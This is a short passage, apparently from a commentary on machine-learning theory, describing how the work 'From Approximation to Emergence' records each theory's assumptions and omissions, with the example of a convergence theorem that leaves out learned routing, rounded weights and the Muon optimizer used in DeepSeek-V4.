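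*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests a way to state those limits. For each theory, it records what the mathematics controls, what the theory assumes, and which phenomena the theory leaves out. It also labels statements as theorems, proof sketches or empirical laws. For the convergence theorem on tame losses, the omissions would include learned routing, rounded weights and Muon, all of which DeepSeek-V4 uses.
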